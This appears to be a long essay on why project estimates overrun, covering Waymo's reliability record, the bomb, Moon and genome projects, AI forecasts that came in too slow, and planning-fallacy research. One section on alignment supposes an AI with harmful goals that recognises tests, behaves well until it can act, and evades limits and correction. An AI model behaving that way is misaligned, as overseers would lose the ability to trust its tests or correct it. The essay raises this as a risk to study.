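Engineers often describe reliability by its number of nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.99999% of the time has seven. Suppose that each extra nine, which cuts failures tenfold, takes the same effort. A system that has two nines and needs seven is then only two sevenths, or 29%, finished. If the first two nines took two years, the other five will take five more. Someone who sees the system working 99% of the time could easily think it was almost finished.

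Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had a car at about this stage in 1995. It steered itself for 98.2% of a roughly 2,850-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. Waymo's public service opened 25 years later.

California requires companies to report how often a safety driver has to take over during testing, which allows a rough check of the model. Google's cars averaged about 1,240 miles between takeovers in the year to November 2015, and Waymo's averaged about 13,200 in 2019, so a tenfold improvement took about four years. Companies have some freedom in deciding which takeovers to count, so these figures are approximate. Waymo was also a much larger organisation by 2019, and it had raised more than $11 billion by the end of 2024. Even if each tenfold improvement takes the same number of years, the labour and money required can rise steeply.

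Other evidence fits the model less well. Waymo's average distance between disengagements rose to nearly 30,000 miles in 2020, then fell to about 8,000 in 2021 as it tested more in San Francisco. A car loses some of its reliability when it moves to a harder place. The freeway bans are a more recent example, since software that did well on city streets kept entering closed freeway lanes.

A fix can also fail. In November 2025 Waymo finished installing software meant to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. A year later the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the software had worked, because most of the incidents reported to the regulator had happened after the fix (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

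The model may be too optimistic because rare failures are hard to find. A team has to drive about 100 miles to see a failure that happens once in 100 miles, but about 10 million miles to see one that happens once in 10 million. If effort grew in proportion to those miles, a team at two nines would have done 1/100,000 of the work rather than two sevenths. Simulation and larger fleets keep the actual effort well below what that proportion implies, but engineers can't fix a problem that they haven't anticipated and their simulator doesn't produce.

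Waymo's crash record may show a limit to what better software can do. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, and the figure was the same at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and in many of these another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. Minor collisions did become less common in 2026. In California, Waymo reported about 10 contacts of any kind per million miles in the second quarter and 6 in the third.

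The largest problem with the model is that it treats all failures alike. Waymo's cars fail in some ways very often and in others hardly ever:

| Event | Miles per event | Nines per mile |
|---|---|---|
| A car stops and gets help from remote staff | About 200 | 2.3 |
| Any contact with another vehicle, person or object | About 170,000 | 5.2 |
| A crash that injures someone | About 1.5 million | 6.2 |
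| A crash that seriously injures or kills someone | About 90 million | 8.0 |

The first two rows cover California from July to September 2026, and the others cover five metropolitan areas up to June. By the first measure, Waymo is not much more reliable than the Carnegie Mellon car of 1995, though the two measures are not quite comparable. Waymo's engineers avoided the need for seven nines of independent driving by making a car that usually stops and asks for help when it cannot work out what to do, which turns many potential crashes into delays. Stopped cars also cause problems, especially for fire engines, but they cause far fewer injuries than crashes do.

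### Meeting a smaller goal

Waymo also chose where its cars would drive. It began in suburbs of Phoenix with wide roads and little rain, mapped each area in detail before offering rides, and left freeways for later. It still adds territory piece by piece. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company made this expansion, across five areas, in one week of October 2026. Tesla spent years on software that was supposed to work almost anywhere, but its taxis also operate only in selected parts of a few cities.

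In several earlier cases, including the Oxford dictionary and Friendly AI, the goal grew during the work. Waymo reached a useful product sooner by narrowing its goal. A 2015 forecast that a company would run driverless taxis in the easier parts of a few cities by the early 2020s would have been nearly right, but a forecast for a car that anyone could buy and use anywhere would have needed a much later date.

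It also helped that Google's parent company kept funding Waymo through more than a decade of missed expectations, while Ford and General Motors gave up on their taxi projects. Waymo's success is therefore partly a selection effect, because many more of the companies that made promises around 2016 quit or sold their projects than finished them.

### How far the lesson carries to alignment

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that fail at random. If a language model handles 10,000 test requests without doing anything harmful, the 95% limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A model that received a billion requests a day could still give up to 300,000 harmful responses a day. An estimate of the time needed to build a model that behaves well in tests therefore leaves out any further time needed to make serious failures extremely rare.

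The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful even for cars. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so Waymo had to recall all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at about the same time.

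Copies of an AI model could fail together in the same way. Suppose a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and its operators can study the failure and correct it. If the copies always fail together, all million fail at once about every 2,700 years on average. Testing a thousand copies that always fail together under the same conditions for a day reveals no more than testing one. However, a successful repair of a shared fault fixes every copy.

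Deliberate failures are harder to detect by testing. A construction zone is there whether or not a car is being tested, but an AI system with harmful goals might recognise a test and behave well until it had a chance to act on those goals. The 3/n rule would then not limit the risk, and even millions of successful tests could be uninformative, because the test requests would not be a fair sample of the situations that matter.

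Waymo's safeguards would also be less reliable against an AI system that wanted to avoid correction. Developers can limit what a system may do and have it stop and ask a person when it is unsure, which should help with honest mistakes. But this system would not ask, and it might look for ways around the limits. Developers would need evidence about why it behaves well in addition to how often, for example from studying its internal workings, and carmakers never had to include that work in their estimates.

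## Projects that met their dates and forecasts that proved too slow

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project all finished near or ahead of their planned dates, although each at first looked about as ambitious as fusion power or a cure for cancer. In artificial intelligence, many forecasters since the 1990s have erred in the opposite direction from Simon and Newell, expecting machines to take far longer than they did.

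### The bomb, the Moon and the genome

| Estimate | Expected | Result | Time ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, December 1942 | By mid-1945, $400 million | July 1945, $1.89 billion | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Moon landing, 1961 | By the end of 1969, more than $20 billion | July 1969, $25.8 billion | 0.95 | At most 1.3 |
| Human genome, 1990 | By the end of 2005, $3 billion | April 2003, $2.7 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 |

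Estimates for the atomic bomb began before anyone had produced a nuclear chain reaction. Britain's MAUD Committee (1941), which advised the government on uranium, expected enough material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, provided no major unforeseen difficulty arose. In November 1941, a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences (1941) expected bombs within three or four years if the country made every possible effort. The first test came 3.7 years later. The American committee was confident of the principle, but could only estimate that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily.

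Vannevar Bush, who chaired the committee in charge of the American programme, knew much more when he wrote the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942). Physicists in Chicago had achieved a chain reaction two weeks earlier, and they were at least 95% sure that uranium-235 would explode. Bush saw an extremely small chance of regular bomb production before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the end of June 1945. These odds depended on the project getting the highest priority for materials and staff. President Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December, according to *The Manhattan Project*, and the first bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, 16 days after the last of Bush's dates.

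Bush was much less accurate about money, and had warned that he would be. The MAUD Committee had estimated that a plant separating a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost £5 million, or about $20 million. Bush allowed $150 million for an American plant with the same output and method. By the end of 1945, the plant had cost $512 million to build and run, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

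The overspending helped the project meet its date. Bush's committee did not know which way of making bomb material would work, so it pursued three at once. His industrial reviewers doubted that one of them, electromagnetic separation, could produce enough, and recommended a $10 million pilot plant. The government eventually spent $478 million on that method, and the plant it built did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb. In 1976, fusion planners priced a similar crash programme, called Logic V, but Congress never funded it.

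President Kennedy set Apollo's date as a target when he asked the country in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon and bring him back before the decade was out. The United States then had only 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, according to NASA, and engineers had not yet decided whether to land the whole spacecraft or send down a small lander from lunar orbit. But they knew the physics, and NASA had considered landing plans since 1959, as The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* recounts. The agency therefore had studies to draw on when Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the country could beat the Soviet Union to the Moon.

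Apollo's cost estimate held up well because NASA's administrator, James Webb, rejected his staff's first figure and raised their second. His predecessor had put the cost at $15 billion in November 1960, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, which draws on a biography of Webb, reports that the staff then gave him a figure of $10 billion. He objected that they were assuming "everything's going to work every time". They came back with $13 billion, and he told Congress it would be upwards of $20 billion. The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* puts the total at $25.8 billion, which includes the five landings after the first. The actual cost could therefore be as much as 2.6 times the staff's first figure. Webb in effect took an outside view, though by instinct and without a reference class.

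The Human Genome Project is the only one of the three that finished ahead of schedule and under budget. Its aim was to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. NIH and Department of Energy (1990) planned for about $200 million a year for 15 years, or about a dollar a letter. Biologists could already read DNA, but far too slowly. A 1988 National Academy report, excerpted in The Scientist's *NAS Report*, said that the necessary capabilities "do not yet exist" but that the way to develop them was broadly clear.

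The planners expected to find 100,000 genes, about five times the real number. This error did little harm to their estimate because the work depended mainly on the number of DNA letters, which they knew. Lenat had also counted his material before starting Cyc, but he had to guess how much common sense each encyclopedia article would require. Sequencing technology improved so quickly that the genome planners had to revise their first five-year plan after three years, according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. They were ahead even though Congress had not yet provided the full $200 million in any year.

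The project also benefited from a sensible definition of "finished". NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) defines a finished sequence as one with fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and gaps only where existing technology could not read the DNA. The 2003 sequence met that standard, with fewer than 400 gaps. The missing parts held few genes but made up about 8% of the genome, and Nurk, Koren and colleagues did not fill them in until *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022). If the original promise meant every letter, the time ratio is about 2.

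### AI forecasts that were too slow

According to NHGRI, many scientists in 1990 were deeply sceptical that the Human Genome Project could meet its goals. They were judging other people's work, as were most of those who have underestimated AI.

The board game Go is the best-known case. In 1997, after Deep Blue won at chess, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. The reporter who interviewed him called this the prevailing wisdom in a New York Times article that appears in the Deccan Herald as *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*. Less than 19 years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, as Science News' *Year in review* (2016) reported.

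Game programmers had a mixed record as forecasters. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, said in 2007 that Go would take about ten years, which was nearly right. He doubted that Monte Carlo search, which tests moves by playing out many random games, would matter much in the winning program, but AlphaGo combined a form of it with neural networks. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had built one of the strongest Go programs, also guessed ten years, but it took two. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* says people had thought AlphaGo's earlier victory over the European champion was at least a decade away. After the paper appeared, two forecasting sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of beating Lee Sedol.

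Later forecasts are easier to score because they come with numbers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist who had questioned MIRI's plans in 2013, commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks, or standard tests of AI. One was MATH, a set of math contest problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the forecasts with the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does the same for the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025.

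| Measure | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, contest problems | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
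| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The MATH forecast was the worst miss. The forecasters had expected models to pass 50% only in 2025. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, to forecast the score for 2026, and they gave about a 75% chance that it would still be below 50.3%. Luck made the error somewhat larger, since the winning result came out on the day of the deadline. But generalists did not do much better in the next round. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records on general questions, at first gave a 95% chance that the 2024 score would be below 55%. The score reached 69.6% in 2023. AI experts in the same tournament came closer, and Steinhardt's own forecast was slightly too fast.

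The 2025 survey shows that forecasts aren't always too slow. Its median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close, and one was too high. The respondents were mainly junior people in AI who followed the subject closely, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even this group underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half.

Mathematics again moved faster than expected in 2026. A January forecast discussed in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave only a 20% chance that by the end of the year an AI could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. The post counted the forecast as essentially beaten, though readers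 doubted that an AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. Across ten predictions, the post estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected, although AI agents were still far from able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar puzzle environments, shows that a low starting score is a poor guide to how long models will take to do well. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

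### Workers and onlookers

Bush, Webb and the genome planners were estimating work that they would run. If it turned out harder than expected, they could ask for more money, try another method or settle for a sequence with gaps. Hut and most of Steinhardt's forecasters were predicting when someone else would get a result. They had no say in how much effort anyone made and often didn't know what the leading teams were trying.

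The psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross found a similar difference in experiments on everyday tasks. People underestimated how long they themselves would take, but not how long others would. This fits the history of board games. Simon and Newell, who were writing chess programs themselves, expected a computer to become champion in about a quarter of the time it took.

The two groups are also answering different questions. Suppose ten teams work on a problem independently, and each has a 10% chance of solving it in any given year. A single team needs ten years on average, so a team that promises success within three years will usually be late. But the chance that at least one team succeeds in the first year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the first success takes about a year and a half on average. If an onlooker uses one team's ten years as a forecast for the whole field, the forecast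 will be far too slow, even though that team judged its own work correctly.

Experts can also be outsiders to the work they are forecasting. Coulom knew as much about computer Go as almost anyone, but his forecast could hardly allow for a large company putting far more people and computers into the problem than he had. Machine learning researchers who answered a 2016 survey on future AI milestones did only modestly well. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, according to a post from Rethink Priorities. This score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

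People can work on a project and still estimate it inaccurately, as those who tried to build general AI did. The three successful projects are also famous partly because they succeeded, so they are not good evidence of how often such estimates hold.

### Whether safety research will speed up as well

Forecasts of how long alignment will take could prove too slow, as the forecasts for Go and MATH did. The best reason to think so is that AI systems can increasingly do the research. Much of alignment work is writing code, running experiments and proving theorems, and models have improved at coding and mathematics faster than most people expected. A small staff at MIRI worked on its mathematical problems for years. If AI agents could do a year of that work in a month, an estimate based on the pace of human researchers would be much too long.

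The best counterargument is that AI has advanced fastest where success is easy to define and check. Planned Obsolescence says the milestones in its forecasts were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Epoch AI similarly notes that the tasks in AI research benchmarks give much cleaner feedback than real research does. No one can check a claim that a new model will never deceive its users the way a computer can check a proof.

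One of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest measured robustness, the ability of an image classifier to label pictures correctly after someone has altered them slightly to fool it. In the first year, progress was somewhat slower than forecast on robustness and faster than forecast on the other three. This is direct evidence, but it comes from one test over one year, and labelling small pictures is very different from aligning a capable AI, so it shows only that safety and ability need not improve together.

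Faster safety research would not be enough by itself, because the same AI systems also speed up capabilities research. Suppose alignment needs 20 more years at the present pace and dangerous AI is 10 years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment needs 10 years and dangerous AI is 5 years away, so alignment still takes twice the time available. For alignment to finish first, AI would have to speed it up more than twice as much as it speeds up capabilities research. That seems more plausible for proofs and software tools, which researchers can check quickly, than for judging whether a system's goals are safe.

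## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares one or two of the main estimates from each case. Planners had a "working theory" if they knew enough to say which design should work and to list most of what remained to be done.

| Estimate | Goal | Testable? | Working theory? | Condition | Years promised | Years taken by late 2026 | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
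| Dartmouth organisers, 1955 | An advance on at least one of four aims | Loosely | No | A selected group works together | 0.2 | Group never formed | None |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer chess champion | Yes | In part | The rules allow it | 10 | 39.5 | 4.0 |
| US Congress, 1970 | The conquest of cancer | No | No | Money and planning | 6 | At least 56 | At least 9 |
| US officials, 1975 | Breakeven in laser fusion | Yes | In part | None stated | 3 | 47 | 16 |
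| US fusion planners, 1976 | A demonstration power plant | Yes | In part | $15.5 billion and good results | 22 | At least 50 | At least 2.3, ignoring the unmet condition |
| Lenat's team, 1985 | A program that learns mostly by itself | Loosely | No | Later articles need few new entries | 10 | At least 42, counting from the start of work in 1984 | At least 4.2 |
| Singularity Institute, October 2000 | AI that surpasses human intelligence | Loosely | No | Funding, amount unstated | 8 to 10 | At least 26 | At least 2.6 to 3.3 |
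| Goertzel, 2010 | A program with a toddler's abilities | Loosely | No | $25 million and 33 people | 5 | Condition never met | None |
| Google, 2012 | Self-driving cars for ordinary people | Yes | Mostly | None stated | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Bush, 1942 | An atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | Top priority for staff and materials | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Kennedy, 1961 | A Moon landing | Yes | Yes | Money from Congress | 8.6 | 8.2 | 0.95 |
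| Genome planners, 1990 | The human DNA sequence | Yes | Yes | About $200 million a year | 15 | 12.5 | 0.8 |

The theory column is the easiest to fill in unfairly, because people are tempted to conclude after a failure that the planners had no theory. Statements from the time support several of the entries. Spiegelman said in the early 1970s that cancer researchers lacked an equivalent of Newton's laws, and GAO warned in 1979 that fusion still faced "formidable physics and engineering problems".

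### Vague goals and missing theories

Some of the projects that ran furthest behind schedule had goals that nobody could test. Doctors had no agreed standard for what would count as conquering some 200 diseases at once, and people still argue about what counts as general AI. The goals of the atomic bomb, Moon landing and genome projects were easy to check. A narrow goal also lets planners leave work out. NASA had intended to explore space in stages over several generations until Kennedy asked for a landing within the decade, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012).

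The fusion planners and Simon and Newell also had testable goals, but they were late. The fusion goal was more demanding than it looks, because ERDA wanted a plant that was safe, environmentally acceptable and cheap enough to compete, since utilities would have to choose to buy others like it. Stine (2009) points out in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* that the bomb and the Moon rocket were mainly for the government's own use, so neither had to succeed in a market.

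Even when milestones are clear, an estimate's score can depend on which milestone is used. ITER (2024) delayed the start of operation by nine years but full plasma current by only three, from 2033 to 2036. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* gives the 2036 date.

The lack of a working theory fits the pattern of overruns in the table better than a vague goal does. Planners with a working theory finished at about the promised time, while those without one overran by a factor of at least 2.6 in every case where the ratio can be calculated. The theory didn't have to be complete. American scientists were confident in 1941 that an atomic bomb was possible, long before they knew how much uranium it would need.

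People can reach a goal without much theory. *How Medical Know-how Progresses* (Nelson, 2007) describes how surgeons learned to replace a clouded lens in the eye with a plastic one. Hardly any of the advances they used depended on a better understanding of the eye. Language model developers likewise had no theory of intelligence. Without a theory, planners may reach the goal much later than they expect, or much sooner, as happened with Go.

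### Problems that appear only during the work

Planners who succeeded and planners who failed both often ran into problems they hadn't listed. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the bomb they had designed. They had to switch to a much harder design, in which explosives crush the plutonium from all sides. The original estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to Stine, and by 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much.

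Surprises alone therefore don't explain long delays. The Manhattan Project could absorb them because it was pursuing several methods at once and the government kept paying. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that about 80% of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and only 4% to the Los Alamos laboratory. Most of the work was building and running factories, and extra money can speed up that kind of work.

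Building the laser at Livermore's National Ignition Facility was mainly engineering. It cost $3.5 billion instead of the planned $1.1 billion, and engineers finished it in 2009 instead of 2002, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility likely to miss target success date again* (2012). That article dates the start of construction to 1995, while Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* gives 1997. Construction therefore took either 2 or 2.4 times as long as planned, depending on the start date.

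Getting the fuel to ignite depended on discovery, and the overrun was larger. The scientists aimed to do it by 2012, three years after the facility opened, but took about 13 years, roughly four times as long. Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* reports one of the problems, that the shell around the fuel either imploded too slowly or mixed with the fuel. A review panel said at the time that deadlines for this kind of research were "often unrealistic". By 2016 the responsible agency was promising only to find out by 2020 whether the laser could achieve ignition, AIP reported. The scientists achieved it in 2022.

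### Failures that must be very rare

Only the developers of self-driving cars were late mainly because serious failures had to be extremely rare. The other late projects ran into trouble long before they had to meet such a demand. None of the successful projects had to meet it, so they don't show how much it would have delayed them. Apollo crews landed on six of seven attempts, and the genome standard allowed up to one wrong letter in 10,000. A taxi that crashed once every 10,000 miles would crash about 50 times as often as a human driver.

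### Money and the need to ask for it

Fusion researchers and the builders of general AI both blamed a lack of money. Apollo, by contrast, got its money after Kennedy's request, when Congress approved the first in a series of "massive increases" for NASA (Haigh 2019). According to Stine, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, compared with 0.1% for federal research on energy technology.

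By 2008 the U.S. government had spent $118 billion on energy research since the first oil crisis, more than the $98 billion it spent on Apollo (both in 2008 dollars). It spread the energy money over 35 years and many technologies, but in the late 1970s it was spending about $7 billion a year, the same annual rate as Apollo.

Money probably helped the bomb and Moon projects finish on time. But Cyc, ITER and the cancer programme also had steady funding and were late, while the genome project got ahead of schedule on less money than its planners had asked for. A shortage of money can explain some delays, including part of the delay to the American demonstration plant, but it doesn't explain delays in general.

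The need to attract funders doesn't separate the failures from the successes either, because the successful planners also needed money. Bush had to persuade Roosevelt, and NASA and the genome scientists had to persuade Congress. Needing money may still make estimates worse. According to Physics Today, the ignition laser began partly as a way to save the Livermore laboratory, whose future was in doubt after the Cold War, so its supporters had a strong reason to be hopeful about costs and dates. But people also underestimate when they aren't asking for money, as Simon and Newell did when they made their predictions in a banquet lecture.

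The successes thus show that neither unexpected problems nor the need to attract funders is enough to cause a long delay. They don't show whether goals, theory or money mattered most, because the bomb, Moon and genome projects all had a testable goal, a working theory and enough money. Among the failures, ITER and the ignition laser had testable goals and steady money but an incomplete theory, and both were late. This slightly suggests that theory is the most important of the three, though the evidence is only a handful of famous cases.

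### Why the Moon was easier

Nelson asked a broader version of this question in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*. He wanted to know why a society that could put people on the Moon could not provide safety, health and good education for many of its own citizens. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* summarises his answer. The people behind Apollo largely agreed on what they wanted, had a decent idea of how to achieve it, and could easily tell what worked. They needed only funding from the public. With poverty, people disagree about the causes and what would count as success, and any solution depends on how millions of people behave.

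The economist Mariana Mazzucato has argued that governments should use Apollo's methods on problems such as poverty and climate change. A review of her 2021 book *Mission Economy* objects that she doesn't explain how those methods would work when even experts disagree about what the problem is.

In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) examines in more detail why know-how is strong in some fields and weak in others. He accepts that spending matters but gives more weight to how well people can experiment. Aircraft designers could test a new shape quickly and cheaply in a wind tunnel and get a good idea of how it would perform in flight. These tests improved both their aircraft and their theory, which they then used to choose what to test next.

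Teachers can't work this way. A method that succeeds in one school often fails in another, partly because nobody can specify exactly what the first teachers did. The lasting effects may also take years to appear. Nelson calls it "a poor bet" to spend heavily on improving practice in a poorly understood field. He would fund the underlying science first, though he concedes that scientists often make this argument to serve their own interests.

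In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy researcher, turned these ideas into three rules, reported in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. They expect research to solve a social problem quickly only when:

- a technology contains most of what is needed to get from the problem to the solution
- people can judge its effects by uncontroversial standards
- the research improves a standard technique that already exists.

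Vaccines meet all three conditions, which helps explain the appeal of the theory that viruses cause most cancers. But researchers faced many cancers, some easier to study than others. Nelson observed in 2002 that doctors could cure Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer but not breast or prostate cancer. He linked the slow progress on breast cancer to the difficulty of getting clear evidence about which treatments worked.

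Slow feedback is part of that difficulty. A blood test can show within weeks whether a drug is working against leukaemia, but breast cancer can return more than ten years after treatment. The American death rate from breast cancer has still fallen by more than 40% since 1989, so slow feedback seems to delay progress without preventing it.

Fusion is harder for Nelson to explain. His 1977 book implies that it should have resembled the Moon landing, since researchers agreed on the goal, understood the nuclear reaction and could measure the gain. His later argument about experiments fits better. Researchers have no equivalent of a wind tunnel, because small machines don't reliably show how plasma will behave in large ones, so a convincing test needs a machine close to full size. JET started in 1983, and ITER, its much larger successor, is due to start research in 2034, 51 years later.

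Researchers at the ignition laser could change the target or the laser pulse and try again far sooner. They raised the fusion energy output from a few kilojoules in 2011 to 3,150 in December 2022, mostly through steady changes in design and equipment, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Celebrating the Milestone of Ignition*.

### What a late project delivers

Cancer researchers produced large benefits without finding a general cure. Each effective treatment could save lives before others were found, and Wellerstein thinks calling the War on Cancer a failure is perhaps unjustified. Fusion researchers have learned a great deal of physics, but a reactor that produces two-thirds as much power as its heaters deliver cannot be a net source of electricity.

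The overrun ratio doesn't capture this difference. Suppose planners expect two programmes to take 20 years each, at $1 billion a year, but both need 60 years. Both have a ratio of 3. If a government gives up on both after 20 years, it has spent $20 billion on each. It keeps a third of the benefits from a programme that produces them in proportion to the work done, but gets nothing from one that produces them only when complete. Apollo's goal was also all or nothing, but Congress had to wait only eight years for the result.

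AI researchers eventually reached several of their early goals with neural networks, a method most of the first planners had not chosen. McCarthy and colleagues had neural networks on their list but thought the problem needed more theoretical work, and Lenat and Goertzel chose other designs. Neural networks eventually advanced quickly despite weak theory, which fits Nelson's view that progress can continue without strong science if people can try variations and judge the results reliably. Developers can judge a language model's results, for example, by immediately checking its predictions against real text.

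The overrun ratios for early AI therefore measure how long people waited for a different method, rather than how much longer the planned work took, because in most cases nobody finished that work. Developers could not build large language models until they had fast chips, of a kind that companies first developed largely for video games, and huge amounts of text that people had put online for other reasons.

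## What large samples show about overruns

A dozen famous estimates can't show how large an overrun is normal, but psychologists, economists and management researchers have compared estimates with results for thousands of less famous tasks and projects. Very few of these were open-ended research, so some samples are much more relevant to it than others.

### Students and their theses

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students in Canada, all near the end of an honours thesis, when they would hand it in. Each student gave a best estimate, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as badly as possible.

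| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 1.6 times their best estimate, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date. That average leaves out four students who hadn't finished two semesters later. If two semesters last about 240 days, including them would raise the average to at least 75 days. The predictions were still informative, since students who named later dates tended to finish later.

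In a second study, students predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They took about 1.8 times as long as they expected, though on average they had been at least 70% sure of finishing on time. These experiments measured when students finished, not how many hours they worked. Students with outside deadlines had 12.9 days before the work was due. They expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. Their finishing dates followed the deadlines closely, so they probably missed their predictions mostly because they put the work off, whereas fusion researchers missed theirs for other reasons.

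Buehler and colleagues also had students think aloud while predicting, and the students mostly took the inside view. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about problems that might come up.

### The curriculum committee

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, by Kahneman and Lovallo, describes the classic example of the planning fallacy, which comes from Kahneman's own work. In 1976 Kahneman belonged to a team in Israel writing a high-school course on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the team would need to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

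Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated this team slightly below average. His own written estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish, three to five times as long as its members had predicted. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and schools hardly used the course.

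This is one anecdote, told by a psychologist whose theory it fits, so it can't show how common such errors are. But the team's work was closer to research than a student thesis is, because they were making something new and did not know all the steps.

### Faulty memories and short tasks

Some psychologists think people do consider how long past tasks took but misremember it. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks of less than two minutes and underestimate longer ones, and they made the same errors whether remembering or predicting.

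If bad memories cause bad predictions, correct information should improve the predictions. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld told students how long they had actually taken on a similar task, and their predictions improved. Both explanations can be true. The curriculum expert remembered the other teams but ignored them, while many people never record how long their work takes.

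Company data seem to contradict the finding about short tasks. The Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports that programmers tend to underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones. The two patterns may come from sorting the tasks differently. Suppose each task takes 8 or 12 hours, at random, and programmers' estimates are also 8 or 12 hours, at random. The tasks that took 12 hours had an average estimate of 10, so someone who sorts by actual time will conclude that programmers underestimate long tasks. But the tasks estimated at 12 hours took 10 on average, so someone who sorts by estimate will conclude the opposite.

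### Large projects and software

Dan Gardner told Mind Tools (*Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*, 2023) that his co-author, Bent Flyvbjerg of the University of Oxford, has collected results for more than 16,000 large projects, including dams, highways, Olympic Games and computer systems. Gardner said that just under half met their budgets, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

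In these percentages, a project that is a week late counts the same as one that is ten years late. The average overrun is more useful here. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, from strategy+business, gives a mean cost overrun of 62%, or a ratio of actual to estimated cost of about 1.6. Most of these projects used technology that already worked, so they are a poor comparison for research.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared final costs with budgets for 4,677 computing projects. The median ratio was 1.0, and underruns were about as common as overruns. The mean was 1.8 because a few projects ran far over budget. The worst had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

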